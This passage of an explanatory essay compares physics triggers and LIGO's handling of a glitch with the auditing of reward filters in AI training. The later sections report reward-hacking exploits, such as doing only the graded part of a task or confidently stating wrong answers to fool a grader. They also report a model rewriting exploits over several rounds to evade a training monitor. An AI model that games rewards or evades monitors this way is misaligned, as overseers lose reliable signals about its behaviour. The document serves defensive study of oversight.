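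Random samples help much less with very rare events. Roughly one proton collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so a million random collisions would almost certainly contain none. Physicists could design triggers for the Higgs boson because they knew from theory which particles it would decay into. They have no such guide for a particle nobody has predicted.

In 2024 the CMS experiment started collecting data with AXOL1TL, an anomaly trigger that runs a small neural network in the first stage of event selection. The network is trained on zero-bias data, which is recorded without selecting for particular kinds of event, so that it learns what ordinary crossings of the proton bunches look like. It scores each crossing in about 50 nanoseconds, and the trigger keeps those that look least ordinary. Many of these will be detector faults or odd combinations of known processes, which physicists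 sort out later.

AXOL1TL uses much the same kind of information as the detector that Miao and colleagues built to flag exploits, but it gives unusual crossings a better chance of being saved, whereas a reward filter based on unusualness takes reward away. A training team could copy the physicists by using an anomaly score to choose rollouts for an independent check, then basing the reward on the result of that check. It could set the cutoff according to how many checks it can run.

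### A glitch on top of a real signal

On 17 August 2017, LIGO's detectors at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, recorded gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, an event now called GW170817. The signal was stronger at Livingston, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 compared with 18.8 at Hanford. But a burst of instrumental noise had hit the Livingston detector about 1.1 seconds before the merger, so the automatic search reported the event from Hanford's data alone.

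The software set the Livingston data aside for good reason. Similar glitches occur every few hours at each site and usually have nothing to do with gravitational waves. But this time, NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger. Scientists looked at the Livingston data and saw a clear signal with the glitch on top of it. They alerted astronomers about 40 minutes after the merger.

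The electronics had been overloaded for less than 5 milliseconds of a signal that lasted about 100 seconds. Scientists removed the glitch and combined the Livingston data with data from Hanford and the Virgo detector in Italy. About five hours after the merger, they told astronomers that the source lay within about 31 square degrees of sky. A telescope found it less than 11 hours after the merger. If the system had deleted the Livingston data along with the glitch, astronomers would have had to search a far larger area.

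When a successful rollout contains a badly formed command, Xiaomi's training process leaves the command out of the update and still reinforces the rest. This method suits flaws that did not cause the success, so a team would first have to check that the program still works without the flagged part.

### Auditing a filter in training

Training teams can store their data more easily than CMS can. One of Xiaomi's training steps involves at most 3.7 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would fill about 15 gigabytes at four bytes each. A team can therefore keep all the rollouts its filter flags and revisit them when it has a better detector, as NASA's team did with its low ozone readings. In 2026, Anthropic re-examined stored transcripts from its models' tests, found an incident it had missed, and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning.

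Checking a random sample of the flags stays practical even in a very large run, because a fixed number of checks gives about the same precision however many flags there are. Suppose a run with 100 million rollouts, the size of Beam's, flags 1% of them, and engineers check 1,000 of those million flags at random. If 50 turn out to be legitimate, about 5% of all the flags are false rejections, with a plausible range of 3.8% to 6.5%. That would be about 50,000 legitimate rollouts, most of them probably routine.

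Checking a larger share of rollouts where losing one would matter most makes the sample more useful, provided the team corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Each checked rollout represents a number of flagged ones, just as each event from a loose trigger represents the events that the trigger skipped. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 rollouts on tasks where others in the group also succeeded, and 500 that were the only success in their group. If the team checks 100 of each, every checked rollout represents 100 flagged ones in the first set and 5 in the second.

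| Flagged rollouts | Number | Checked | Found legitimate | Estimated total legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other successes in the group | 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Only success in the group | 500 | 100 | 15 | 75 |

The estimate is 275 false rejections out of 10,500, or 2.6%. Without the correction, adding up the checks would give 17 out of 200, or 8.5%. The separate figures also show the filter is wrong about 15% of the lone successes, which the overall rate would hide.

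Random checks are good at finding common faults. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, an error exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught it. The chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is about 1 in 4,000, although a reviewer would still have to recognise the error. But if only one flagged rollout in 10,000 is a real discovery, 1,000 random checks have only about a 10% chance of including one.

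Planted cases can help with rare events because the team decides how many to plant. Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of realistic exploits, and it detected about 90% of them often enough that they would have been treated as a severe problem. This figure is a share of the planted exploits, not of all exploiting rollouts. The exploits it missed included doing only the part of a task that would be graded and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

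This test measures false acceptance. Gravitational-wave astronomers have tested for false rejection. In September 2010, a few people secretly added a false signal to the data from LIGO and Virgo. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and wrote a paper about it before learning in March 2011 that it had been planted. A training team could test for false rejection by hiding verified but unconventional solutions among real rollouts. It would need to remove them before the update, since the policy did not produce them.

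### When the policy adapts to the filter

These methods work especially well in physics because filtering doesn't change later events. Protons collide the same way whichever events CMS saves, so a trigger that catches 90% of one kind of event in May will catch about 90% in June unless the equipment changes. In training, however, the rollouts that pass the filter shape the policy that produces the next ones.

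Anthropic's planted exploits suggest how well an adaptive opponent could evade a monitor. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite exploits that the monitor reliably caught to make them harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every exploit would still have counted as a severe problem. With up to ten rounds of rewriting, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of them below the severe level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

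A model can also adapt indirectly. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the exploits a team observes may push the model towards less noticeable ones. Repairing tasks carries some of this risk too, since the remaining exploits will be the ones the monitor cannot detect. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its outer layer of monitoring separate from the tests it uses to develop repairs, much as researchers hold back a final test set.

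Checks may also be less independent in training than in physics. LIGO's two detectors are 3,000 kilometres apart, and their glitches do not coincide. A different kind of instrument detected the gamma rays from GW170817. Xiaomi's grader for office tasks, by contrast, is an earlier version of the model in training, so an argument that misleads one could mislead the other. Running a program on new inputs avoids this weakness, as does having a human review the program without seeing the policy's explanation of it.

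An audit of a reward filter also goes out of date as the policy changes, a problem that a measurement of a detector's trigger doesn't have. A team that checks 1,000 flagged rollouts early in a run learns how the filter treats the policy at that point. To learn how the filter treats the later policy, the team has to draw a new random sample and plant new cases based on the strategies the policy has learned since.
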